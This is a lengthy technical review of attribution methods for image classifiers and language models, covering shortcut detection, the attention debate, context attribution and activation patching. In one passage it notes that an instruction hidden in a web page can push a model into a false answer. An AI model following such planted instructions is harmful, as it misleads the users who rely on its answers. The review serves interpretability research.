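| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods found the tag, and results for stripes were similar, but none found the blur. The blur figures need checking, because the paper's appendix also lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the known-signal measure for blur.

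False alarms were common. In the dog photographs, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal network that ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would learn nothing about whether the network used it. This may be partly because a tag has sharp edges, which some methods highlight regardless of what the network has learned.

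The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. By the paper's rule of thumb, similarity was weak for three of the four methods, so the maps of spurious networks looked different from those of normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut. That is reasonable, because a user normally has only one network, and a map can be different without looking wrong. But the scores alone are not enough to establish this, and they would be easier to interpret alongside a comparison of two normal networks.

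### What people do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class responds to a concept that someone has defined with example images. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

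| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When participants had no warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, so the maps made people hesitate but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell below the midpoint only among participants who had both a warning and concept scores. People can't use concept scores to test for a shortcut until they have thought of it and collected examples. About a quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning, so experienced engineers might do better.

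People did much better in an earlier experiment with text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One relied heavily on message headers and authors' names. They trained the other on data from which they had removed many of these words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on religious and atheist websites |
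|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone judging by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the wrong classifier. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the right one after comparing the two classifiers' explanations side by side. In a second experiment, workers read explanations of the original classifier and marked words it should not use. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the websites.

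The difference may be that anyone can see that an author's name has nothing to do with religion, whereas a bright patch on a dog photograph needs more interpretation. The newsgroup workers also knew there was something to find, because they were choosing between two classifiers or looking for words to delete.

Adebayo and colleagues review several other studies with discouraging results. In 2020, Alqaraawi and others found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images. In a large 2021 study of image tasks, Nguyen and others found that showing people attribution maps was no more effective than showing them the most similar training images.

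In 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others showed people the coefficients of a linear model of house prices and found that the participants still struggled to spot the model's mistakes. These coefficients are completely faithful to the model, so even a perfect attribution method might not help people find bugs.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. They first tested the three measures on heatmaps of pure noise. The known-signal score was 0.965, close to the 1.000 of a perfect heatmap. The constant in the SSIM formula may explain this, because two maps that vary little compared with that constant score close to 1 whatever they contain.

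Their own test replaces the human user with a second classifier, which looks at a heatmap and guesses whether the network behind it is spurious. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 of these networks, and Cardozo and colleagues measured its accuracy on the other 60. Guessing would give 50 percent. With integrated gradients, the accuracies were:

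| Shape collection | Test images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | All | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| dSprites | Unmarked classes, no shortcut in the image | 59% | 69% | 61% |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | All | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3dshapes | Unmarked classes, no shortcut in the image | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The second and fourth rows are surprising because the classifier almost always correctly identified whether the network was spurious, even though the heatmaps came from images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class it marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing suspicious in the 3dshapes examples.

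The two papers are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person with one network would notice a problem, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the heatmap contains any trace of one. Cardozo and colleagues also trained their classifier on 70 networks with the shortcut it was looking for, so the shortcut was not really "unknown" in the sense that matters to a developer. The classifier may have learned only how the two groups of networks differ in general, and its output doesn't identify the shortcut. A developer who could train 70 networks with a suspected shortcut could test for it far more easily by adding it to a few images. Still, the result suggests that better tools could extract more from heatmaps than people can see in them.

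### When the shortcut is missing from the picture

An attribution map of the input is especially likely to miss a shortcut when the feature it relies on is absent from that input. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause.

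Bacha and George therefore apply attribution to the training images. To find the ones that most affected the prediction, they compute the direction in which a training step on each image would move the network's weights, and compare it with the direction for the test image. The more closely the directions agree, the more the training image helps the network with the test image. They then compute how much this agreement depends on each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares.

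They checked the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They kept only the top-ranked 20 percent of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. Across 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the error measure for the test image fell by an average of 0.078. When they kept a random 20 percent instead, it rose by an average of 0.083.

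This supports the pixel rankings, but the red square is a single demonstration, and anyone would notice that shortcut in the training pictures. It doesn't show that the method would reveal subtler shortcuts, such as a blurred background or a difference in contrast.

### Confirming, discovering and clearing

Attribution can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the shortcut and explaining the class associated with it, since a map for another image or class may not show it. Because they also found false alarms, developers still need to confirm a highlighted tag by editing the image. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method beforehand by training a model that has to use a known shortcut and checking whether the method highlights it.

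Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is harder, but the horse tags and the aeroplane padding show that it is possible. The chance of success depends partly on how common the shortcut is. A random sample of ten horse pictures would include at least one tag 89 percent of the time if a fifth of the pictures had tags, but only 10 percent of the time if one in a hundred did. Grouping the attribution maps of a whole dataset makes rare shortcuts easier to find, but only if the shortcuts leave a recognizable pattern in the maps. Shortcuts based on blur or contrast may not.

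None of these studies supports using attribution maps to conclude that a model is free of shortcuts or bugs. The sheep classifier's map looked sensible even though the network had learned to detect a red square. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means that, for complete and linear methods, even a score of zero doesn't rule out dependence on a feature. The spurious score is better evidence that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut because it measures how the predictions change when the shortcut is added, but it covers only the shortcuts that the developer thinks to test.

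## Can attributions explain what a language model writes?

Language models already compute numbers that look like attributions. An attention mechanism gives each position in a text a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The weights require no extra computation and make a neat heatmap over the words, so many researchers presented them as explanations.

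### The attention debate

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*, using BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. BiLSTMs are recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. The tasks included classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of words both lists put in the same order. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, which means the lists agreed on 54 to 74 percent of pairs. Correlations with the effect of deleting each word were similarly low. In simpler networks that process every word separately, attention matched the gradients much better, at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layers cause the low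 correlations. In a recurrent network, the vector at a word's position also carries information about the surrounding words, so the attention weight there doesn't apply to that word alone.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For one film review, the network had given a positive verdict a probability of 0.01 and attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same output. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

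Different attention weights can produce the same output when many positions carry the same evidence. If the vector at every position would produce a logit of −4.6 by itself, any weights that sum to 1 also produce −4.6, a probability of 0.01. Across the datasets, Jain and Wallace often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where the prediction depended on a few informative words, so moving attention away from them changed it.

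Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their second experiment. They objected that the experiment searched for new attention weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced those weights. They proposed four tests of their own.

The first test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaces learned attention with equal weights. This made almost no difference to performance on two news datasets, so the paper dropped them as useless for the debate. The second test retrains the network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. Attention varied little for short film reviews, but a lot for hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis.

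The third test applies attention weights taken from elsewhere to a network that processes each word in isolation. The fourth trains an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The table gives F1 scores for the predictions, so higher is better.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
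|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

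The simpler network did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful than the recurrent network's on every dataset except anemia, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weights. Still, on long film reviews, an adversary matched the original network's F1 score with clearly different attention, though the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search.

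Neither paper settles whether the words with high weights caused the prediction. In the third test, a second network makes the predictions, so the test shows that attention marks words useful for the task, but not which words the first network relied on. The adversary is also a separate network, and two networks can arrive at the same predictions in different ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may provide *an* explanation, but advise against treating it as the only true one. Jain and Wallace's results rule out that stronger claim for these networks.

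### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

Modern language models are transformers, which have many attention layers, each with several "heads" that compute their own weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, has 1,024 heads. Each head gives its own heatmap, so someone has to decide which heads to show or how to combine them. As in vision transformers, each layer also mixes information between tokens, so the blending that Jain and Wallace attributed to recurrence also happens here.

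A head's weights also leave out the information it passes on. For each earlier token, the head computes a "key" and a "value". It matches the key against a "query" from the current token to set the weight, and the value is the information it passes on. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 contributed by a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5.

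Relevance propagation can follow both the attention weights and the values, but its usual rules break down at two points, one of which is the softmax that turns matching scores into weights. Two scores of 0 give weights of 0.5 each, and a rule that splits an output in proportion to its inputs can't split 0.5 between two inputs of 0. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It handles the softmax with a Taylor expansion, which uses the function's slopes at the actual scores.

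Suppose those two tokens have values of 4 and 0, so the head outputs 2. The slope of the output with respect to a token's score is the token's weight times the difference between its value and the output. That gives 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 for the first token and 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1 for the second. If both values were 2, both slopes would be 0, and moving attention from one token to the other would not change the output, as happens when shuffled weights leave a prediction intact.

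The other difficulty is that an attention head multiplies attention weights by values, which makes gradient times input count the output twice. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the output is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) handles the softmax as AttnLRP does and avoids the double counting by sending half of the signal back through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. The method, LTP, starts from the direction in the model's internal space that raises the logit of a chosen token and carries it back to the input in a single backward pass.

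They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests that replace tokens with zeros. The table gives the share of the correct answer's probability that remains when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, minus the share that remains when they are removed, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
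|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Averaged attention beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, a better result than its reputation since 2019 would suggest. Rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, did worse than the simple average. When the answer sits in one phrase of a passage, attention finds it almost as well as LTP does. On film reviews, where the evidence is scattered, LTP does much better. As in other deletion tests, part of each effect may come from the unfamiliar input that deletion creates.

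LTP took 129 seconds on the passages, while a method that tests each part in a separate run took 5,371 seconds. LTP's scores don't satisfy completeness, because the Taylor expansion loses about 2.3 percent of the relevance in every layer. They also explain a logit, so they miss evidence that raises a token's probability only by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

### Choosing what to explain

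A classifier makes one prediction per input, whereas a language model makes one for every token it writes. In the answer "The bridge opened in 1932", "1932" probably comes from a sentence in the prompt, while "in" comes mostly from English grammar. A user who wants to check the date needs an attribution for that token alone. A user who wants to know which document shaped the reply needs an attribution for the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36.

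Shilpika and colleagues score a prompt token by dividing the answer's probability with that token by the answer's average probability over all the tokens that could fill the same position, weighted by how likely each one is, and taking the logarithm. Suppose three words could fill the position, with probabilities of 0.2 for the original and 0.5 and 0.3 for the other two, and the answer's probability is 0.8 with the original and 0.1 with either of the others. The average is 0.24, so the score is log(0.8/0.24), or about 1.2.

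The input units can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. Sentences are common for long contexts because there are fewer of them to test than tokens, and the text usually stays readable after one is removed. SPEX can also score interactions between units.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and others introduced in 2024, applies LIME's idea to the sentences in a model's context. It removes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the model is to still give its original answer, and fits a linear surrogate with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero.

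In this example, the question is when a bridge opened, and the context has three sentences: (1) "The bridge opened in 1932." (2) "It has eight lanes." (3) "Crowds attended the opening in March 1932." The table gives invented log-odds for the answer "1932" with each of the eight subsets of these sentences as context.

| Sentences about the date | Without sentence 2 | With sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
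| Neither | −3 | −2.8 |
| Sentence 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Sentence 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Both | 3 | 3.2 |

When every combination counts equally, a sentence's coefficient is the average over combinations that include it minus the average over those that don't. The coefficients here are 3.5, 0.2 and 2.5. A penalty that shrinks each one by 0.5, stopping at zero, leaves 3, 0 and 2, so the sentence about lanes drops out. Removing one sentence at a time from the full context would give 2, 0.2 and 1. The values for the two sentences about the date are lower because each sentence can partly replace the other.

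Each removal requires one run of the model, which only has to score the existing answer, not write a new one. Removing every sentence of a 100-sentence document in turn takes 100 runs. Fitting a sparse surrogate can take fewer runs if only a handful of sentences matter.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with three other methods. With Llama 3 8B, from 2024, ContextCite scored 0.97 and 0.87 on two question-answering datasets and 0.94 on news articles for predicting the relative effects of different removals, where 1 is perfect. That test suits ContextCite, which fits its surrogate to removals of the same kind. Another of the methods, AttriBoT, is a fast approximation to removing one sentence at a time. With Qwen3-8B, from 2025, removing AttriBoT's top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's likelihood much more than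 removing ContextCite's.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

If the model had learned about the bridge in training, its log-odds might already be 3 with no context. Every sentence would then score close to 0, including the one that states the date. A low score can therefore mean either that a sentence is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it.

Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity documents. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark and added six passages to each, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning. They then used attribution methods to rank the passages for the model before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite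 and the two other methods based on the answer's probability shifted downward. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned from, but every method did about as well as chance.

They treat the changed rankings as a fault, arguing that a passage that supports the answer still contributes when the model already knows its content. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and if that model would give the same answer without the passage, a score near zero correctly describes the passage's effect.

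Earlier work that they cite separates contributive attribution, which identifies sources that changed the output, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the statement, as a citation should. An instruction hidden in a web page may cause a false answer that nothing on the page supports, and a manual may confirm an answer that the model would have given anyway. Removing a passage tests whether it changed the output, but testing whether it supports the statement requires reading it and checking that the statement follows from it. A system that discards low-scoring passages may therefore remove the evidence a reader needs to verify the answer.

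Redundant passages cause a similar problem even when the model lacks the knowledge. For Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57 percent of the accuracy that the full context added. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7 percent, presumably because other passages contained the same information.

### Tracing a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons in steps, the prompt may influence the answer mainly through sentences the model has already written. Many methods ignore those sentences and add up only the prompt's direct influence. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), includes both direct and indirect influence. It scores every earlier sentence for its effect on each new one, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies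 the rescaled scores along each path back to the prompt.

Suppose a prompt states that (1) Anna has 3 boxes, (2) each box holds 4 pens and (3) she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10".

| Sentence written | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "12 − 2 = 10", traced back by CAGE | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |

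Direct influence gives prompt sentence 3 all the credit for the final answer. CAGE passes the 0.6 back through the first calculation, so all three sentences receive a share of the credit. Like Grad-CAM's ReLU, CAGE discards evidence against the answer.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, combining it with five existing attribution methods. In deletion tests on three datasets, CAGE improved on direct influence in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The average improvement was 11 percent on two datasets and 16 percent on arithmetic problems.

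They also inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and counted how many original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this figure by 40 percent on average, but the measure is poor, and the deletion tests are better evidence. With three original and two irrelevant sentences, an original sentence counts if it receives between 0.17 and 0.5 of the credit. A method that gave every sentence 0.2 would therefore get a perfect result without distinguishing original sentences from irrelevant ones. CAGE tends to spread credit over more sentences, and some of its gain may come only from that.

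### Scores that rise because more text remains

Some recent tests of attribution keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off between important and unimportant tokens, but it favors methods whose scores are high on average. For example, two methods might score three tokens at (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). The proportions are identical, but the test keeps 0.7 tokens on average for the first method and 1.4 for the second, so the model sees more of the input with the second.

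Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found large differences in the number of words kept under each method on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept about 80 words, integrated gradients 18 and value zeroing 8. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison on the test of whether the retained words were sufficient. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random scores, and it kept 62 words.

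Huang and Chan repair the test by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of (0.81, 0.25, 0.04) keep 37 percent of the text on average, and their square roots, (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), keep 53 percent while preserving the order. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5 to 95 percent and average the results.

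With that control, every method beat random scores on sufficiency when averaged over five datasets, and no method clearly led. On the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words, three methods did no better than random scores for Llama, and three others did no better for Mistral-7B, another open model. Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but for one of them its lead came from a single dataset, and plain attention and value zeroing did better over the other four.

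Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the models need more context to do the task. Either way, a short list of highlighted words was not a reliable substitute for the prompt.

Results are better when attribution methods score whole passages. In Trinh and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning, gained as much accuracy from the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM as it did from six passages. When those three were removed, the model lost 44 percent of the gain.

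These experiments all used open models, mostly with 3 to 32 billion parameters. LTP and Grad-ELLM need a model's internal activations, so they can't run on a model offered only as a service. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given answer, but chatbots don't normally show it. Users can still remove a passage and ask again, though the wording of the new answer may differ by chance.

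## How did attribution move from inputs to the inside of the network?

The methods described so far mostly score parts of the input. Researchers now use the same calculations for component attribution, which scores parts of the network, such as attention heads, neurons and the connections between them. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the field developed on blogs and forums, separately from other research on explaining models, and language researchers at first accused it of "rediscovering" existing methods. The charge is fair for component attribution, because its standard score, a gradient multiplied by a distance from a baseline, was already used to score inputs.

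In a transformer, researchers can easily replace one component's output and run the rest of the model as usual, because the components all work through a shared structure. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every attention head and every MLP block (a small fully connected network that processes one token at a time) reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

### Replacing one activation

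Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In the usual test task, indirect object identification, the clean prompt might be "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave the ticket to", which the model should complete with "Tom". The corrupted prompt changes the second "Anna" to "Tom", so the right answer becomes "Anna". To test one attention head, researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output. They then run the model on the clean prompt, replacing the head's output with the saved one, and measure the change in the logit of "Tom" minus the logit of "Anna". If this difference drops from 3 to 1, the head's effect is −2.

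The corrupted prompt serves as the baseline, so the scores reflect only what differs between the two prompts, as Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching*. A component that signals that a name should come next behaves the same way in both, so it scores about zero even if it is necessary.

The direction of the replacement also affects which components are found. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run finds necessary components, while putting clean activations into the corrupted run finds sufficient ones. Suppose the output is max(a₁, a₂), and both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so this test misses both, as occlusion would. Restoring either one alone brings the output back to 1. For min(a₁, a₂), corrupting either one alone lowers the output to 0, and restoring either one alone changes nothing.

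Activation patching needs one run of the model per component. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single 1,024-token prompt.

### Estimating every replacement at once

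Attribution patching, the method Nanda introduced, replaces the extra runs with a first-order approximation. If L is the measured output and a is a component's activation, then

L(a_corrupted) − L(a_clean) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂L/∂a

with the slope taken on the clean prompt. When the activation is a list of numbers, the products are added up. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the slopes for every component in the model. Nanda puts the saving for the GPT-2 XL example at about 30,000 times.

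The approximation has the same saturation problem as the plain gradient. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − a), with a clean activation of 2 and a corrupted one of 0, actual patching changes the output by −1, but the estimate is 0. Patching in the other direction starts from a = 0, where the slope is 1, so the estimate is 2 although the true change is 1. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful, because a researcher will discover them by actually patching the top candidates, whereas a component with a score of 0 won't be among those candidates.

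On GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but bad for the first MLP block and for the whole residual stream. One reason is normalization, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), normalization divides it by its length of 5, and the output is the first entry, 0.6. Replacing the stream with (−3, −4) changes the output by −1.2. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the estimated change is −6 × 0.128 + 8 × 0.096 = 0. The estimate is zero because the gradient is at right angles to the stream, while the patch changes the stream only along its own direction.

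In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy use the same formula to score connections. They multiply the change in one component's output by the slope at another component's input, then delete the lowest-scoring connections. The remaining connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out the task. They report that this method, edge attribution patching, was better at finding circuits than earlier automated methods, which actually patched the connections instead of estimating the effect.

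### Repairs borrowed from input methods

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and others introduced in 2024, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the saturated example, this gives the correct −1. But EAP-IG moves the whole input, so all the activations change together, whereas real patching changes only one. For example, if the output is a₁ × a₂ and both activations fall from 1 to 0, EAP-IG gives each −0.5, but patching either one alone changes the output by −1.

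Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the length in the normalization step as a constant. In the example above, the estimate is −6/5 = −1.2, which is exact because both streams have the same length. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

AtP\* makes two changes. The first deals with attention weights near 0 or 1, which barely respond to small changes in the matching score between a query and a key. If a patch moves a score from 6 to −6 and no other token's score changes, the weight might fall from 0.998 to 0.002, but extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a fall of only 0.03. AtP\* recomputes the weight with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, much as DeepLIFT uses the change across a whole nonlinearity.

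The second change deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a head raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part as −10, the estimate is 0. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds the absolute values of the results and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a model with five layers, blocking the later layer gives 10 and blocking any other gives 0, so the head scores 10/4, or 2.5. That is too high, but it puts the head on the list for real patching.

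Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes. If the output is a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the first-order estimate is 4 and the second-order term adds another 4, giving the true change of 8. For large changes, they split the move into several steps and correct each one.

The saturated example separates these repairs. The true change is −1:

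| Method | Input method it resembles | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Gradient times difference from baseline | 0 |
| EAP-IG, many points | Integrated gradients | −1 |
| RelP | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 |
| AtP\* | DeepLIFT, for queries and keys only | 0 |
| Second-order correction, one step | None | 0 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | Integrated gradients | −0.8 |

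A ReLU that is off has zero slope and zero curvature, so a method that uses only the clean activation can't detect that the ReLU would switch on. The successful methods sample other points between the clean activation and its replacement.

### How closely the estimates match real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The table gives each method's correlation with real patching for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

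| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, and the gain for MLP blocks was often very large. Its worst results were for Qwen2 7B, the largest model, which is a bad sign for even larger models. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all half the correct size could still have a correlation of 1.

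Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
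| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

For Pythia 410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, errors still ranged from 32 to 64 percent across the models after five steps. The corrupted prompts in those tests replaced a real token with a random one, which may change the activations a lot.

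Their diagnosis is more useful than their correction. They found that the curvature that matters is in the network downstream of the component. It was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so correcting only the component can miss most of the error.

The correction takes at least one extra backward pass for each component. A real patch takes one forward pass, which is about half as much computation, and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score that flags doubtful estimates, and report that correcting only the flagged heads gives 97 percent of the benefit with 28 percent of the computation. But the score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, so computing it already requires the one-step correction.

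The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and others published in 2025, tests how well methods find whole circuits. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the network did best. But a method can find a good circuit without scoring each component accurately. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method designed for this kind of circuit measure, on individual heads and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons.

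These comparisons are the main gain from moving inside the network. Researchers often disagree about what pixel scores should measure, but all the methods in these tables estimate the effect of one defined replacement, which anyone with access to the model can carry out. Kramár and colleagues include this check in their procedure. They estimate every component's effect, patch the highest-scoring components to measure their actual effects, and then patch random groups of the rest to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

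Real patching can also give misleading results. When researchers disable one of the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name, "backup" heads in later layers copy it instead, so a head that normally matters can appear unimportant. A patched run also combines activations from two prompts, and that combination may not occur on any single prompt.

### Scoring connections between learned features

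A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of neurons can be hard to interpret. Marks and others introduced sparse feature circuits, which use features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, plus an error term for what the features miss.

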